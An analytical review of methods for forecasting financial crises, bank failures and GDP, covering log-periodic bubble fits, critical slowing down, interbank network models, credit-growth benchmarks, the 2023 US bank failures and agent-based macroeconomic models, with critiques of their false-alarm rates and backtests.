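*Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* (Brée, Challet and Peirano, 2010) explains why adding a single day of data can shift the estimated critical date. Some combinations of the seven parameters strongly affect how well the curve fits, while others hardly matter. For the 1987 crash in Hong Kong, the fit was more than a billion times as sensitive to the most important combination as to the least important. The critical date had little effect on the fit because changing the phase, φ, could largely offset a change in the date.

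They then created 1,000 artificial price series that followed the formula exactly, apart from realistic noise. The average estimate of the end date was accurate from about 60 trading days before the end. But a forecaster has only one series, and the typical error for a single series was about half the remaining time. If the fitted end date is 60 trading days away, the 60% window runs from about day 35 to day 85, and the 95% window from tomorrow to about day 120.

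Of the 25 windows in the November 2010 forecasts, 24 were at least as wide, relative to the time remaining, as this calculation implies. So these windows don't seem too narrow, although Brée and colleagues suspected that published windows were. But the calculation assumes that prices follow the formula, and real prices may not.

In 2013, Filimonov and Sornette rewrote the formula to remove φ from the hardest part of the search, which made fitting more stable. The best curve is now easier to find, but the rewritten formula describes the same curves, so the data are no more informative about the date.

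James Feigenbaum found that the evidence for log-periodic oscillations before the 1987 crash disappeared if he left out the last year of data. Sornette and Johansen replied in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* that removing the data closest to the critical date is naive because they are the most informative. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it implies that the method would have given little warning a year ahead.

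### Finding the pattern in noise

Estimates of how often the method raises false alarms differ widely. Grobys (2025), in *Log-periodicity*, cites Li Lin and colleagues, who found the pattern in only 0.2% of artificial series generated by GARCH. Grobys instead shuffled actual S&P 500 returns, which destroys any pattern in their order, and applied a common test for whether the formula fits. The test should have given a false positive 1% of the time, but it gave one in 85% of the monthly series and 83% of the daily ones.

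This happens because a flexible curve fits almost any series closely, so the leftover errors look well behaved even when the pattern isn't there. With corrected thresholds, the actual S&P 500 data showed no significant pattern in 1871–2022 or in the years before the 1987 crash. Sornette's group used additional filters, so the 83% is not an estimate of its false-alarm rate. However, studies that relied on the standard thresholds need rechecking.

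Brée and colleagues checked another claim of few false alarms, which was based on five bubble signals in the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008. They defined a crash as a fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks and found 12. Only two of the five signals preceded a crash. The other three were false alarms, and ten crashes had no signal before them.

Supporters can reply that the method is meant to detect only crashes that end bubbles, not those caused by outside news. *Are cryptocurrencies real financial bubbles?* (2026) applies this distinction to Bitcoin. The method signaled a fall of about 30% in December 2017 in advance, but not a fall of 28% that September. The study attributes the September fall to Chinese restrictions on new digital currencies. This explanation may be right, but if researchers classify a crash only after seeing whether the method caught it, no missed crash can count against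 the method.

### Calls that are still open

In December 2024, Grobys fitted the formula to gold futures in *Is gold in the process of a bubble formation?* and predicted that a bubble would end around 6 October 2029. It is too early to judge the forecast, but there are reasons to doubt it. Every fit gave an ω of about 15. Grobys took this as a sign of stability, but 15 was the highest value the method allowed. His later study found that the evidence for the pattern in gold was not significant at the usual 5% level.

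The forecast date may also be wrong. The data cover 8.5 years, but the model's time scale makes them 5.9 years long, apparently because Grobys treated trading days as calendar days. Correcting this would move the forecast to early 2032. Grobys also reported a false alarm for July 2007, which is earlier than the end of the data behind it. The same correction helps the method here, because it moves that date to early 2011, about six months before gold peaked.

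Warnings about shares in artificial intelligence (AI) companies are more common but harder to score, and most do not use complex-systems methods. Grotteria and Othen (2026), in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, used 170 years of financial journalism to put the probability of an AI bubble at 97%. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) used a statistical test for explosive price growth and found ongoing bubbles in the chipmakers TSMC and Micron, but none in the Nasdaq index. A bubble diagnosis without an end date is hard to score because there is no day on which it can be shown to be wrong. Ma (2026), in *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%*, reports analysts' forecast that shares will fall 21% in 2027, which is specific enough to score when that year ends.

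Forecasters can easily match a vague warning to later events. Fortune (2026) reported in June that South Korea's main share index had fallen by 10% within about a week of a record high. Anyone who had predicted "a correction" could count this as a success, even if prices after the fall were still far higher than when they gave the warning.

### Slower recovery before a tipping point

Another possible warning sign is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small shocks as it nears a tipping point. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for it before sudden changes in lakes and climates.

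Suppose that half of any deviation from normal carries over to the next day. A shock of 10 then shrinks to 5, 2.5 and 1.25 over the next three days. If 90% carries over, it shrinks only to 9, 8.1 and 7.3. Consecutive values are then more alike, which statisticians measure as higher autocorrelation. Each new shock also adds to more of what remains from earlier ones, so the typical deviation is twice as large even if the daily shocks stay the same size. Rising variability alone is ambiguous, because larger shocks could also cause it.

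In 2016, Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues looked for both signs before major crashes of the past century in three US and two European share indices. Variability rose strongly, but they found no critical slowing down. They concluded that the markets had probably not been close to a tipping point, and that increasingly large shocks had pushed them into a crash. They suggested using rising variability as a warning, but acknowledged that it could give false alarms.

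Cees Diks, Cars Hommes and Juanxi Wang reached a less negative conclusion in 2019. They found evidence of critical slowing down before the crash of October 1987 but mixed results for later crises. The disagreement may partly reflect how researchers remove the long-term trend from prices before measuring autocorrelation. Subtracting a very smooth trend line leaves slow swings in the data, which raise the autocorrelation, while subtracting one that follows prices closely removes them.

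Slowing may also be hard to find in share prices, because traders who noticed a slow, predictable recovery would buy early and speed it up. It might be easier to find in something that traders can't arbitrage as readily.

The signal can be weak even without such traders. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) tested warning methods on communication networks. Critical slowing down gave a warning in three of 12 collapses, shortly before they happened. A machine-learning classifier caught all 12 without false alarms, but it needed labelled examples to learn from, and financial history contains few crashes.

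### Warnings from who lends to whom

The Dutch warning signal mentioned at the start came from a 2013 study by Tiziano Squartini, Iman van Lelyveld and Diego Garlaschelli. They used quarterly data from 1998 to 2008 to compare the network of loans between Dutch banks with random networks. When the random networks matched only the real network's total number of links, a difference appeared abruptly in 2008, too late to be a warning. When the random networks also matched each bank's number of links, the real network began to drift away from them in 2005. In an even earlier period, the real network contained unusual loops of debt, which may have led banks to underestimate the risk that borrowers would default.

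The signal disappeared when the researchers reconstructed the network from each bank's totals, so most supervisors could not have seen it. The study also covers only one country and one crisis, so it can't show how often such a signal is a false alarm.

Camelia Minoiu and colleagues had more crises to work with because they studied financial links between countries. In a 2015 paper, they found that a banking crisis was more likely after a country's own connections had increased and its neighbours' had decreased, even after controlling for economic conditions. This suggests that network data contain some extra information. To be useful as a warning, though, the data would have to improve on forecasts from simpler figures that most countries already publish.

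### Credit growth as a benchmark

Growth in lending is the simplest of these figures. In a 2012 study of 14 countries from 1870 to 2008, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor found that rapid credit growth over five years predicted financial crises. Given one crisis year and one ordinary year picked at random, their model gave the crisis year the higher risk about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

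Robin Greenwood and colleagues combined data on credit and asset prices in a 2022 study of 42 countries since 1950. Their warning applies when three-year growth in credit to businesses or households is in the top fifth of past cases and growth in share or house prices is in the top third. A crisis followed within three years in about 40% of these cases, compared with about 7% when neither was high. The warning doesn't identify the month of a crisis, and most warnings aren't followed by one within three years. But it needs only two published data series, and it is based on dozens of crises instead of one.

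A simple price rule also provides a benchmark for bubble forecasts. In an earlier study, Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You found 40 cases since the 1920s in which a US industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and far outpaced the market. In 21 of them, prices fell by 40% or more within the next two years. The LPPL forecasts gave much narrower date ranges, but for much smaller falls, and nobody has shown that the formula adds any predictive information beyond the fact that a price has doubled.

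### Why good detectors still give false alarms

If crises are rare, many of the alarms from even an accurate detector will be false. Suppose crises begin in 4% of years, so 1,000 years of data, pooled across countries, contain 40 crises. A detector that catches 80% of them gives 32 correct alarms. If it also gives an alarm in 10% of the 960 ordinary years, it gives 96 false alarms, so only a quarter of its alarms are correct.

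| False alarms in ordinary years | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 96 | 25% |
| 5% | 32 | 48 | 40% |
| 1% | 32 | 10 | 77% |

Predicting the month in which a crisis begins is harder. The same 1,000 years contain 12,000 months, and a crisis begins in only 40 of them. If a detector still catches 80% of crises and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other months, it produces about 1,200 false alarms, and fewer than 3% of its alarms are right. For half of its alarms to be right, it would have to give a false alarm in only about one in 370 of those other months.

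## Can network models tell which banks will fail?

Supervisors need to know which banks to examine first, and they can't learn this from a warning about the whole financial system. Network models can help them choose, because each simulated crisis produces a list of failed banks. Researchers can test such a list by running the model on balance sheets from before a real crisis and comparing the simulated failures with the real ones. Few have done this, although hundreds of US banks failed after 2008.

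### Scoring a list of failures

Suppose a model flags 300 of 2,500 banks as likely to fail, and 100 banks then fail, including 60 that it flagged. Its true-positive rate, the share of failed banks it flagged, is 60%. It also flagged 240 of the 2,400 surviving banks, a false-positive rate of 10%. Youden's J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0.5 in this example.

A perfect list scores 1. Naming every bank or none scores 0, and random lists average 0. Predicting that nearly all banks will survive therefore doesn't in itself raise J, but J can be high even when there are many false alarms. In the example, four out of five banks on the list survive.

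### A test on 7,783 banks

*Backtesting macroprudential stress tests* (Ramadiah, Fricke and Caccioli, 2020), published by Germany's central bank, tested a fire-sale model on 7,783 US commercial banks. The test used balance sheets from the end of 2007, which divide each bank's holdings into 14 asset classes. By July 2011, 306 of these banks (about 4%) had failed.

In each simulation, one asset class lost value, some banks sold assets, and the sales lowered prices for all banks. Ramadiah and colleagues varied the size of the initial loss, the effect of sales on prices, and how readily banks sold. At one extreme, banks sell enough to return to their target leverage after any loss; at the other, they sell only when they fail, and a new parameter covers the cases in between. At one middle setting, the bank in the earlier fire-sale example would sell about 17, rather than the 45 needed to return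 to its target.

They tried about 520,000 combinations of settings for each asset class, mostly with a single round of sales. They left out banks that failed from the initial loss alone, so the scores measure only how well the model predicted failures from contagion. They tested every class except cash, 13 in all, and the table shows the results for six of them.

| Asset class that lost value | Average J | Highest J |
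|---|---|---|
| Construction and land development loans | 0.276 | 0.593 |
| Commercial property loans | 0.120 | 0.420 |
| Business loans | 0.043 | 0.215 |
| Home loans | 0.011 | 0.140 |
| Loans to individuals | −0.020 | 0.093 |
| Farmland loans | −0.034 | 0.199 |

Averaged over all 13 classes, the model's J was only about 0.03, so its predictions were close to random and clearly worse than those of a regression that used only each bank's leverage and size. But the model usually beat that regression when construction or commercial property loans lost value.

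Luck is unlikely to explain the best construction result. With 306 failures, picking banks at random would usually give a J within about 0.06 of zero. But Ramadiah and colleagues identified construction and commercial property as the relevant classes by checking which simulations matched the failures. A supervisor at the end of 2007 would have had to guess. Guessing home loans, which many people blamed for the crisis, would have given an average J of 0.011.

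The supervisor would also have needed the right settings. The model predicted best after small initial losses when banks sold assets to restore their leverage, and usually predicted best after large losses when banks sold only if they failed. The number of rounds also mattered. At one setting, banks that always returned to their target leverage brought down so many others in the second round that the model predicted every real failure. But its J fell because it also predicted failure for many more banks that survived.

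Results improved when Ramadiah and colleagues assumed that construction and commercial property loans were ten times harder to sell than other assets. The assumption may be realistic, but they applied it to the two classes they had already found to matter.

### A regression that knows what banks own

The regression on leverage and size was a weak benchmark. Its pseudo-R², a rough equivalent of R² for yes-or-no outcomes, was only 0.01. Ramadiah and colleagues therefore added the share of each bank's assets in 12 of the 14 classes. This raised the pseudo-R² to 0.17, and the new regression appeared to predict failures better than the network model did.

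They report that leverage no longer mattered in the stronger regression. However, the coefficient and standard error for leverage there resemble those for size in the first regression, and those for size resemble the earlier ones for leverage, so the two labels may be swapped in the table.

Ramadiah and colleagues reply that the stronger regression is overfitted to the subprime crisis. It predicts that banks with many construction loans will fail, which would help little if the next crisis began with credit cards. The network model can simulate that crisis and predict different failures, while the regression would predict the same ones as before. They add that researchers built network models mainly to understand contagion and explore scenarios.

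The regression probably wasn't just fitting noise, since it had about 22 failures for each of its 14 variables. Both methods are limited by being fitted to a single crisis, because the researchers chose the network model's initial loss and settings using the same failures. Testing both on another crisis, with all the choices made beforehand, could show which generalizes better.

The network model's flexibility is an advantage for conditional forecasts, but supervisors can get much of it without modelling contagion. They can reduce the value of the assets in question and check which banks run out of capital. For example, if construction loans lose 40% of their value, any bank that held more than 2.5 times its capital in construction loans fails.

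### Do the later rounds add anything?

Huang, Vodenska and colleagues had earlier tested a simpler version of the model in *Cascading Failures in Bi-partite Graphs* (2012). In this version, banks sell assets only after they fail, and the process continues until no more banks fail. They used 2007 data on 7,846 banks, 278 of which later failed, and filled in about a fifth of the asset figures, which had been blank.

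Construction loans again gave the best predictions. The table shows four results that Huang and colleagues highlighted and roughly how many banks these rates imply.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.44 | 139 | 454 | 23% |
| 61% | 10% | 0.51 | 170 | 757 | 18% |
| 72% | 15% | 0.57 | 200 | 1,135 | 15% |
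| 78% | 20% | 0.58 | 217 | 1,514 | 13% |

J improves down the table, while the share of alarms that are correct falls. Even the first list could be useful for deciding where to send inspectors, because a bank on it was more than six times as likely to fail as the average bank, but being on the list would be a poor reason to close a bank.

These are also the best results the model could produce at each false-positive rate, and finding them required knowing which banks had failed. Small changes in the settings can greatly change the results. In some simulations, a slightly stronger effect of sales on prices turned a crisis that most banks survived into one that destroyed nearly all of them.

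Huang and colleagues split the failures in the model into banks that failed from the initial loss and banks that failed later in the cascade. The later group also matched real failures more often than chance would. The researchers concluded that some banks had failed only because of their connections, and that the model could predict failures better than balance sheets alone.

The comparison with chance doesn't establish this. Once the model has calculated how far prices fall, whether a bank fails depends only on its own assets, debts and sales. The later rounds mostly add banks with slightly more capital or slightly fewer construction loans than the first to fail. A simple screen with a lower cutoff might have caught many of the same banks. Huang and colleagues did not compare their model with a balance-sheet regression. Ramadiah and colleagues later did so with their own version of the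 model, and the regression that included asset shares performed better.

### A contagion score for each bank

In *Using Network Interbank Contagion in Bank Default Prediction*, Doyle (2020) studied loans between banks instead of shared assets. He used DebtRank, the method that marks down a loan when the borrower loses capital, to estimate the share of capital that each of about 7,000 US banks would lose through contagion. Using data from each quarter of 2009, he combined this estimate with five standard measures of profits, overdue loans and capital to predict which banks would fail in early 2010.

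A statistical procedure that drops less useful variables kept seven of the 24 quarterly figures, including the contagion score for the last quarter of 2009. An improvement of one standard deviation in that score reduced the odds of failure by about 14%, while the same improvement in the ratio of capital to assets reduced them by about 84%.

Doyle considers contagion "extremely explanatory", but he did not know who had lent to whom. He estimated the loans from each bank's totals using maximum entropy, which assumes that all banks spread their lending across borrowers in nearly the same proportions. In each round, therefore,

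bank's contagion loss ≈ its total lending to other banks × average markdown on interbank loans

The average markdown is nearly the same for every lender. If it is 10%, a bank that has lent 10 to other banks loses 1, and one that has lent 20 loses 2, regardless of which banks actually borrowed from them. Measured as a share of capital, a bank's contagion score is therefore close to a balance-sheet ratio (interbank lending divided by capital) times a number common to all banks.

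Doyle's other measures did not include interbank lending, so the contagion score may have improved the forecasts only by adding that information. He could test this by adding the interbank lending ratio to the regression and checking whether the score still helped. He doesn't report this test, or how well the models predicted without the score.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. Doyle's neural network classified 97.7% of the test cases correctly, but he had copied failed banks at random until they made up half the data. He doesn't say whether he did this before separating the training and test data. If he did, the network could have been tested on copies of banks it was trained on, which could have inflated its accuracy. The copies also make the contagion score look more statistically significant than it is, because each counts as new evidence.

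### Well connected is not the same as likely to fail

*Solvency distress contagion risk* (Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson, 2021), a Bank of England staff paper, tested whether simple measures of a network, such as the average number of links per bank, could explain losses in simulated networks. Supervisors might hope to use such measures instead of running simulations. Several measures explained losses when all the banks had similar size and capital. When the banks differed in realistic ways, based on UK data, the measures were no longer statistically significant for shocks that hit the whole system.

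The main reason was that large, well-connected UK banks also held more capital relative to their loans to other banks. A map of the links alone would make these banks look more dangerous than they were. A simple count of a failing bank's links still helped explain how much damage its failure caused. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson conclude that supervisors should model contagion in detail, but their evidence comes from simulated losses, so it can't show that detailed models predict real failures.

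How much damage a bank's failure would cause is also separate from how likely the bank is to fail. The US Treasury's Office of Financial Research publishes a contagion index that includes connectivity, the share of a bank's unsecured debts owed to other financial institutions. Its *Bank Systemic Risk Monitor* explains that a failure could have a broader impact when connectivity is high. A bank with mostly ordinary depositors would score low on connectivity even if those depositors were about to withdraw their money.

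*Network-based computational techniques to determine the risk drivers of bank failures* (Krause and Giansante, 2018) simulates banking systems in which one bank fails first and every later failure spreads through loans between banks. Network measures improved predictions of which banks would fail in these simulations, and balance sheets played only a minor role. The result shows that connections matter when a modeller assumes that failures spread through them.

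### Capital, bad loans and funding

Balance-sheet models have a stronger record with real failures. *Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) studied 417 US bank failures from 2008 to 2012. Its regressions combined a capital ratio with measures such as bad loans, earnings, property lending and stable deposits, mostly from a year earlier. When a failing bank and a surviving bank were picked at random, the regressions gave the failing bank the higher risk about 96% of the time.

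That figure somewhat overstates how well the regressions would forecast failures. Yang scored them on the data used to fit them, and they included house prices and incomes from the quarter of the failure, which a forecaster would not have had a year before. The fire-sale model also had a harder task, since it used 2007 data to predict failures as late as 2011.

Overall accuracy was about the same with any of three capital ratios. These included the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets, and the risk-weighted ratio, which counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones. Among the largest tenth of banks, the leverage ratio predicted failures better, and adding the risk-weighted ratio did not help. The risk-weighted ratio was better for smaller banks. Yang suggests that large banks have more freedom to use their own risk models, which can make their assets look safer.

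Capital alone was not enough to identify the banks that would fail. In Yang's data, the average failing bank had a leverage ratio of 6.7%, above the 5% that US rules required of a "well-capitalized" bank, but bad loans and repossessed property made up almost 12% of its assets.

Only about 50 of the large banks failed, and hardly any of the largest 100, because the government rescued banks in that group. In every test that uses a list of actual failures, a correct prediction that a large bank will become insolvent counts as a false alarm if the government then saves the bank.

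*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) examines most US commercial banks from 1863 to 2024 and finds failures "highly predictable" from simple accounting figures. Failing banks had rising losses, weakening capital and a growing dependence on expensive funding. Before deposit insurance, many failures involved bank runs, but these too were closely related to weak finances. The same signs recur in very different periods, so the objection that a regression fits only one crisis is much weaker here than for a regression built around construction loans.

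### The failures of 2023

The bank failures of 2023 tested whether network models could predict failures in advance. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March, Signature Bank on 12 March and First Republic Bank on 1 May (Office of Financial Research, 2023). No published network model appears to have predicted any of these failures.

The closest thing to a public forecast was the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's fire-sale index, which estimates the share of their capital that the fifty largest US bank holding companies would lose in a fire sale. *Banking System Vulnerability* (November 2022), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reported that the index had risen to a level last seen in 2012. But it concluded that the system showed "historically low vulnerability" on the index and three related measures. The post did not identify the banks most at risk.

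The index did not include losses on bonds, which had fallen in value as interest rates rose. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 8, and 40 of its assets are bonds whose market value has fallen by 15%. If the bank says it will hold the bonds until they mature, accounting rules let it value them at roughly what it paid, so its reported leverage is 12.5. At market prices, the bank has lost 6, which leaves it with assets of 94, capital of 2 and leverage of 47.

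After the failures, the New York Fed's economists added these losses to the index. Liberty Street Economics' *Banking System Vulnerability* (2023) shows that the revised index rose much more sharply from early 2022, mostly because of higher leverage. The original model therefore lacked a balance-sheet figure rather than a better map of the connections between banks. The revised index still leaves out losses on fixed-rate loans. When a reader blamed such losses for First Republic's failure, the economists agreed that loans carried this risk but said it was harder to measure.

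Simple capital ratios would have missed the bond losses too, because regulatory capital at most banks did not include them. A supervisor could have subtracted the losses from each bank's capital without modelling contagion, using figures banks already had to report. That would have identified weak banks but not the day depositors would run.

The Treasury office's contagion index did no better, according to a critical blog post, *The Warning Bell at the Federal Agency* (Martens and Martens, April 2023). This is not surprising, because the index was designed partly to measure the damage a failure would cause. The runs also spread between banks with similar customers, such as technology and cryptocurrency companies, and data on interbank loans or asset classes don't record that similarity.

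*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) later reproduced some of what happened in a simulation where language models played depositors who heard about problems at other banks. Silicon Valley Bank failed first, First Republic followed, and a regional bank survived. But the researchers already knew the order, and they had given Silicon Valley Bank a higher initial probability of failure and less cash than First Republic. The spread of withdrawals also depended on how much information passed between depositors at different banks, and it changed sharply once that amount exceeded a certain level. To forecast the next run, a supervisor would have to measure that flow of information before the run began.

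## Do agent-based models forecast the economy better than they forecast markets?

Statistical agencies publish a new GDP figure every quarter, so researchers can test economic forecasts much more often than forecasts of crises. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of the Austrian economy that they believe is the first agent-based model to compete with standard forecasting methods.

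### One agent for every Austrian

The model has a separate agent for each of Austria's 8.8 million people and more than half a million businesses. The businesses belong to 62 industries. The model also includes public bodies, a bank, a central bank, and foreign buyers and sellers.

The starting state comes mostly from national accounts, the official record of what each part of the economy produces, earns, spends and owes. If an industry spends 30 cents on materials for every euro of output, so does each simulated company in it. In the version for late 2010, each household plans to spend about 94% of its expected income on consumption. At the start of a forecast, simulated GDP, its components and the size of each industry match the official figures exactly. Data on individual households and firms are usually missing, so Poledna and colleagues give similar agents the same average values.

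Every household and company forecasts national output with the same autoregression:

log(expected output) = α × log(last quarter's output) + β + a random shock

The agents re-estimate α and β each quarter, and forecast inflation in the same way. If a company's customers wanted 1,000 units last quarter and it expects the economy to grow by 0.5%, it plans to make 1,005. It then hires workers, buys materials and borrows if it needs to. Customers choose sellers partly at random, but are more likely to choose large or cheap ones.

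These expectations can be self-fulfilling. If α is 1 and there are no shocks, the equation predicts the same growth every quarter. If that growth is 0.5%, all companies plan to produce 0.5% more, and output grows by 0.5% as long as they have enough workers, materials and equipment. The estimated α is close to 1, so the simulated economy tends to stay near a path of constant growth until a shock disturbs it.

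Poledna and colleagues forecast by averaging 500 runs of the model, all from the same starting state. Each run has different random shocks to expectations, trade, government consumption and the euro-area economy, and different random matches between buyers and sellers. If GDP in a single run typically differed from the average by 2%, chance would shift the average of 500 by only about 0.09%. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the runs share, such as a wrong assumption about how exports behave.

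### Thirty-nine starting quarters

Poledna and colleagues forecast up to 12 quarters ahead from each of 39 starting quarters, from early 2010 to the third quarter of 2019. No forecast ran past the end of 2019. The table shows the typical error (RMSE) for the level of GDP, as an approximate percentage. It includes a vector error correction model (VECM), a VAR that also pulls the series back towards their usual long-run relationships. The figures for the last three models come from their published percentage differences from a benchmark.

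| Quarters ahead | VAR | Autoregression | VECM | DSGE | Agent-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.26 | 0.77 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 4.06 | 2.12 | 1.34 | 2.16 | 2.19 |
| 12 | 5.83 | 2.89 | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.97 |

Twelve quarters ahead, the agent-based model's error was about half the VAR's, but the Diebold-Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.50. This means two equally accurate methods would differ by at least this much about half the time. The 28 forecasts at this horizon overlap heavily, and together they cover only slightly more than three separate three-year periods.

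The VAR comparison covered eight series at five horizons. Five of the 40 differences were significant at the 5% level, compared with about two expected by chance. All five favoured the agent-based model. Three were for a short-term interest rate, one was for inflation and one was for exports.

The VAR was also a weak benchmark for GDP. At 12 quarters, a simple autoregression also had about half the VAR's error, and the agent-based model's errors were 0.98 to 1.06 times the autoregression's. The VECM had the lowest GDP errors at every horizon, 42% lower than the agent-based model's at one year, but Poledna and colleagues did not test whether this advantage was significant. The VECM was worse than the VAR at forecasting inflation a year or more ahead.

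The DSGE model was about as accurate as the agent-based model for GDP. It did much worse on the short-term interest rate, with errors 2.5 to 3.1 times those of an autoregression. Poledna and colleagues accept that newer DSGE features, such as imperfect financial markets and less than fully rational expectations, might improve its forecasts. Their results support the claim that an agent-based model can match standard methods, but not the claim that it forecasts GDP better.

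An agent-based model can also forecast individual industries, though not always accurately. At horizons up to two years, the agent-based model forecast construction significantly better than a VAR fitted to ten parts of the economy. For real estate, its error was 3.7 times the VAR's at three years. Poledna and colleagues attribute this larger error partly to how statisticians estimate rents for the national accounts.

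### Data that forecasters did not have

Poledna and colleagues used revised data, not the figures available at each starting date. Austria's input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, take four or five years to appear. A forecast made at the end of 2010 could not have used that year's table, which was not available until about 2015.

Some of the data also describe periods after the forecast began. The number of people outside the workforce comes from the 2011 census, even for forecasts that start in 2010. Tax rates and spending shares are averages for a whole calendar year, so a forecast from the first quarter uses information about the other three. These figures usually change slowly, so the advantage may be small, but the test can't measure it.

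The benchmarks also used revised data, which makes the comparison fairer. But an autoregression needs only past values of the series it forecasts, while the agent-based model needs detailed tables that arrive years late, so in real use it would have to rely on older ones. Poledna and colleagues left testing the model on only the data available at the time of each forecast to future research.

### Do the millions of agents matter?

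Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025), in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, rebuilt the Austrian model and got similar errors. They then varied the number of agents. With one agent for every 100,000 real ones, the GDP error at 12 quarters was 5% higher than an autoregression's, and at full scale it was 3% higher. Neither difference was significant, and they concluded that the number of agents had no effect on accuracy.

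Their explanation is that the agents are too similar. All agents share the same growth forecast, all companies in an industry use the same technology, and buyers can easily find sellers. If every household spends 94% of its income, for example, total spending is 94% of total income whether there are 90 households or 4 million.

Di Domenico and colleagues also used a VAR with five Austrian series instead of the original eight, which had included euro-area data. Its GDP error at 12 quarters was 2.9%, half the original VAR's and slightly lower than the full-scale agent-based model's. The agent-based model's apparent advantage therefore depended on which VAR it was compared with.

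They next adapted the model to Italy, where the economy was less stable. It forecast GDP up to a year ahead less accurately than both an autoregression and a VAR. It did slightly better over longer horizons, but it did not predict Italy's recession during the debt crisis of 2011–13. Its forecasts soon settled on much the same average path whatever the starting quarter, so they barely reflected whether the economy was expanding or shrinking.

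One likely cause is that the model's autoregressions are fitted to levels of output and trade since 1996. When Di Domenico and colleagues fitted them to growth rates instead, the GDP error one quarter ahead fell by 29%, though forecasts two or three years ahead became somewhat worse. Overall accuracy was about the same whether the model's companies simply made what customers had ordered in the previous quarter or extrapolated the latest change in orders. Di Domenico and colleagues conclude that the model works "primarily as a macroeconometric model", with little contribution from its detailed data on companies and industries.

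A test across the European Union gave similarly mixed results. In *BeforeIT.jl*, Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the Austrian model with growth-rate autoregressions on one-year-ahead forecasts from 2010 to 2019. It forecast investment notably better than a simple autoregression in several countries, including the Netherlands and Bulgaria, but the autoregression tended to forecast GDP and inflation better in many countries.

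### A new model in 38 countries

Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, report much larger gains. Their model adds a housing market, several kinds of loan, and households that differ in age, income and wealth. In the Austrian model, a company short of workers or equipment cuts its production target, which can hold back growth. Companies in the new model take such shortages only partly into account when setting targets. The researchers used neural networks to calibrate some of the parameters.

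They made forecasts for 38 countries from 20 starting quarters between 2013 and 2017, and ran the Austrian model on the same countries. The table gives each model's error divided by that of an autoregression, using the median across countries and starting quarters.

| Variable | Austrian model, 1 quarter | Austrian model, 3 years | New model, 1 quarter | New model, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
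| GDP | 1.03 | 1.10 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Inflation | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Household consumption | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Government consumption | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Investment | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The Austrian model again roughly matched the autoregression for GDP and inflation, and beat it for investment. The new model beat the autoregression on every variable. Wiese and colleagues report that the new model had lower errors than the Austrian model in 33 of the 38 countries. The exceptions include some large economies. For GDP, the Austrian model did better at most horizons in France and Italy.

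The size of these gains depends on how Wiese and colleagues measured errors. Poledna and colleagues scored the average of 500 runs. Wiese and colleagues scored each of 1,000 runs separately and took the median score, so the random shocks in each run add to the measured error. Their description suggests that they also scored the autoregression on 1,000 random paths instead of on its single best forecast.

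This could have made the autoregression look much worse than it was. Suppose its best forecast is typically off by 1 point, and each random path adds an independent shock of the same size. A path is then typically off by about 1.41 points (√2). A model with an equally good central forecast and no random shocks would have a 29% lower error. The autoregression's shocks may also have been too large for the test years, because they were estimated from data that included the 2008 crisis. If they were twice as large as the actual surprises, the model without shocks would have a 55% lower error. Scoring the average path of each model would show how much of the gain remains.

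Wiese and colleagues calibrated the seven parameters that seemed to improve forecasts most, but they don't say which years they used to choose them. If those years included the test period, the test was not fully out of sample.

Using medians also limits what the test shows about crises. The three-year forecasts from the last four starting quarters run into 2020, when the pandemic caused enormous errors. A few such errors barely change a median, so the ratios mostly describe forecasts for ordinary years.

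Some of the tests provide indirect evidence about CANVAS, a version of the Austrian model that the Bank of Canada has used in monetary policy analysis. In CANVAS, each company can adjust its plans and prices to its own demand and costs. Wiese and colleagues included similar adjustments as options, but in all 38 countries, the errors for past GDP growth were lowest with them switched off. This evidence is weak because the adjustments could help within a different model or improve forecasts of inflation.

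### Forecasts made during the pandemic

Forecasts published before the outcome avoid the problem of revised data. In 2020, Poledna and four co-authors used the Austrian model for a policy brief on the pandemic. Its title said that Austria's recovery "can take up to three years", which is hard to test because a recovery within one year would also have fitted. The 2023 paper says that its pandemic forecasts were close to those of Austria's main forecasting institutions, so even accurate forecasts would not show that the agent-based model added anything.

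Anton Pichler and colleagues made a more precise forecast for the United Kingdom. Their model treats each industry as a single agent and traces how a shutdown in one industry affects its suppliers and customers. In spring 2020 they predicted that second-quarter GDP would be 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019, and the official estimate was about 22%. The forecast was impressive, but it covered a single episode. The lockdown had already begun, so they were predicting the effects of a known shock, which is easier than predicting when a recession will start.

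### Why might GDP be easier to forecast?

One year ahead, the Austrian model's typical GDP error was 1.3%, while a random walk's typical error for the S&P 500 was 11.4% in the test described earlier. A simple autoregression forecast Austrian GDP just as accurately as the model did, so simulated agents don't explain the difference. Herding models have a similar record on volatility, where they roughly match a simple statistical method.

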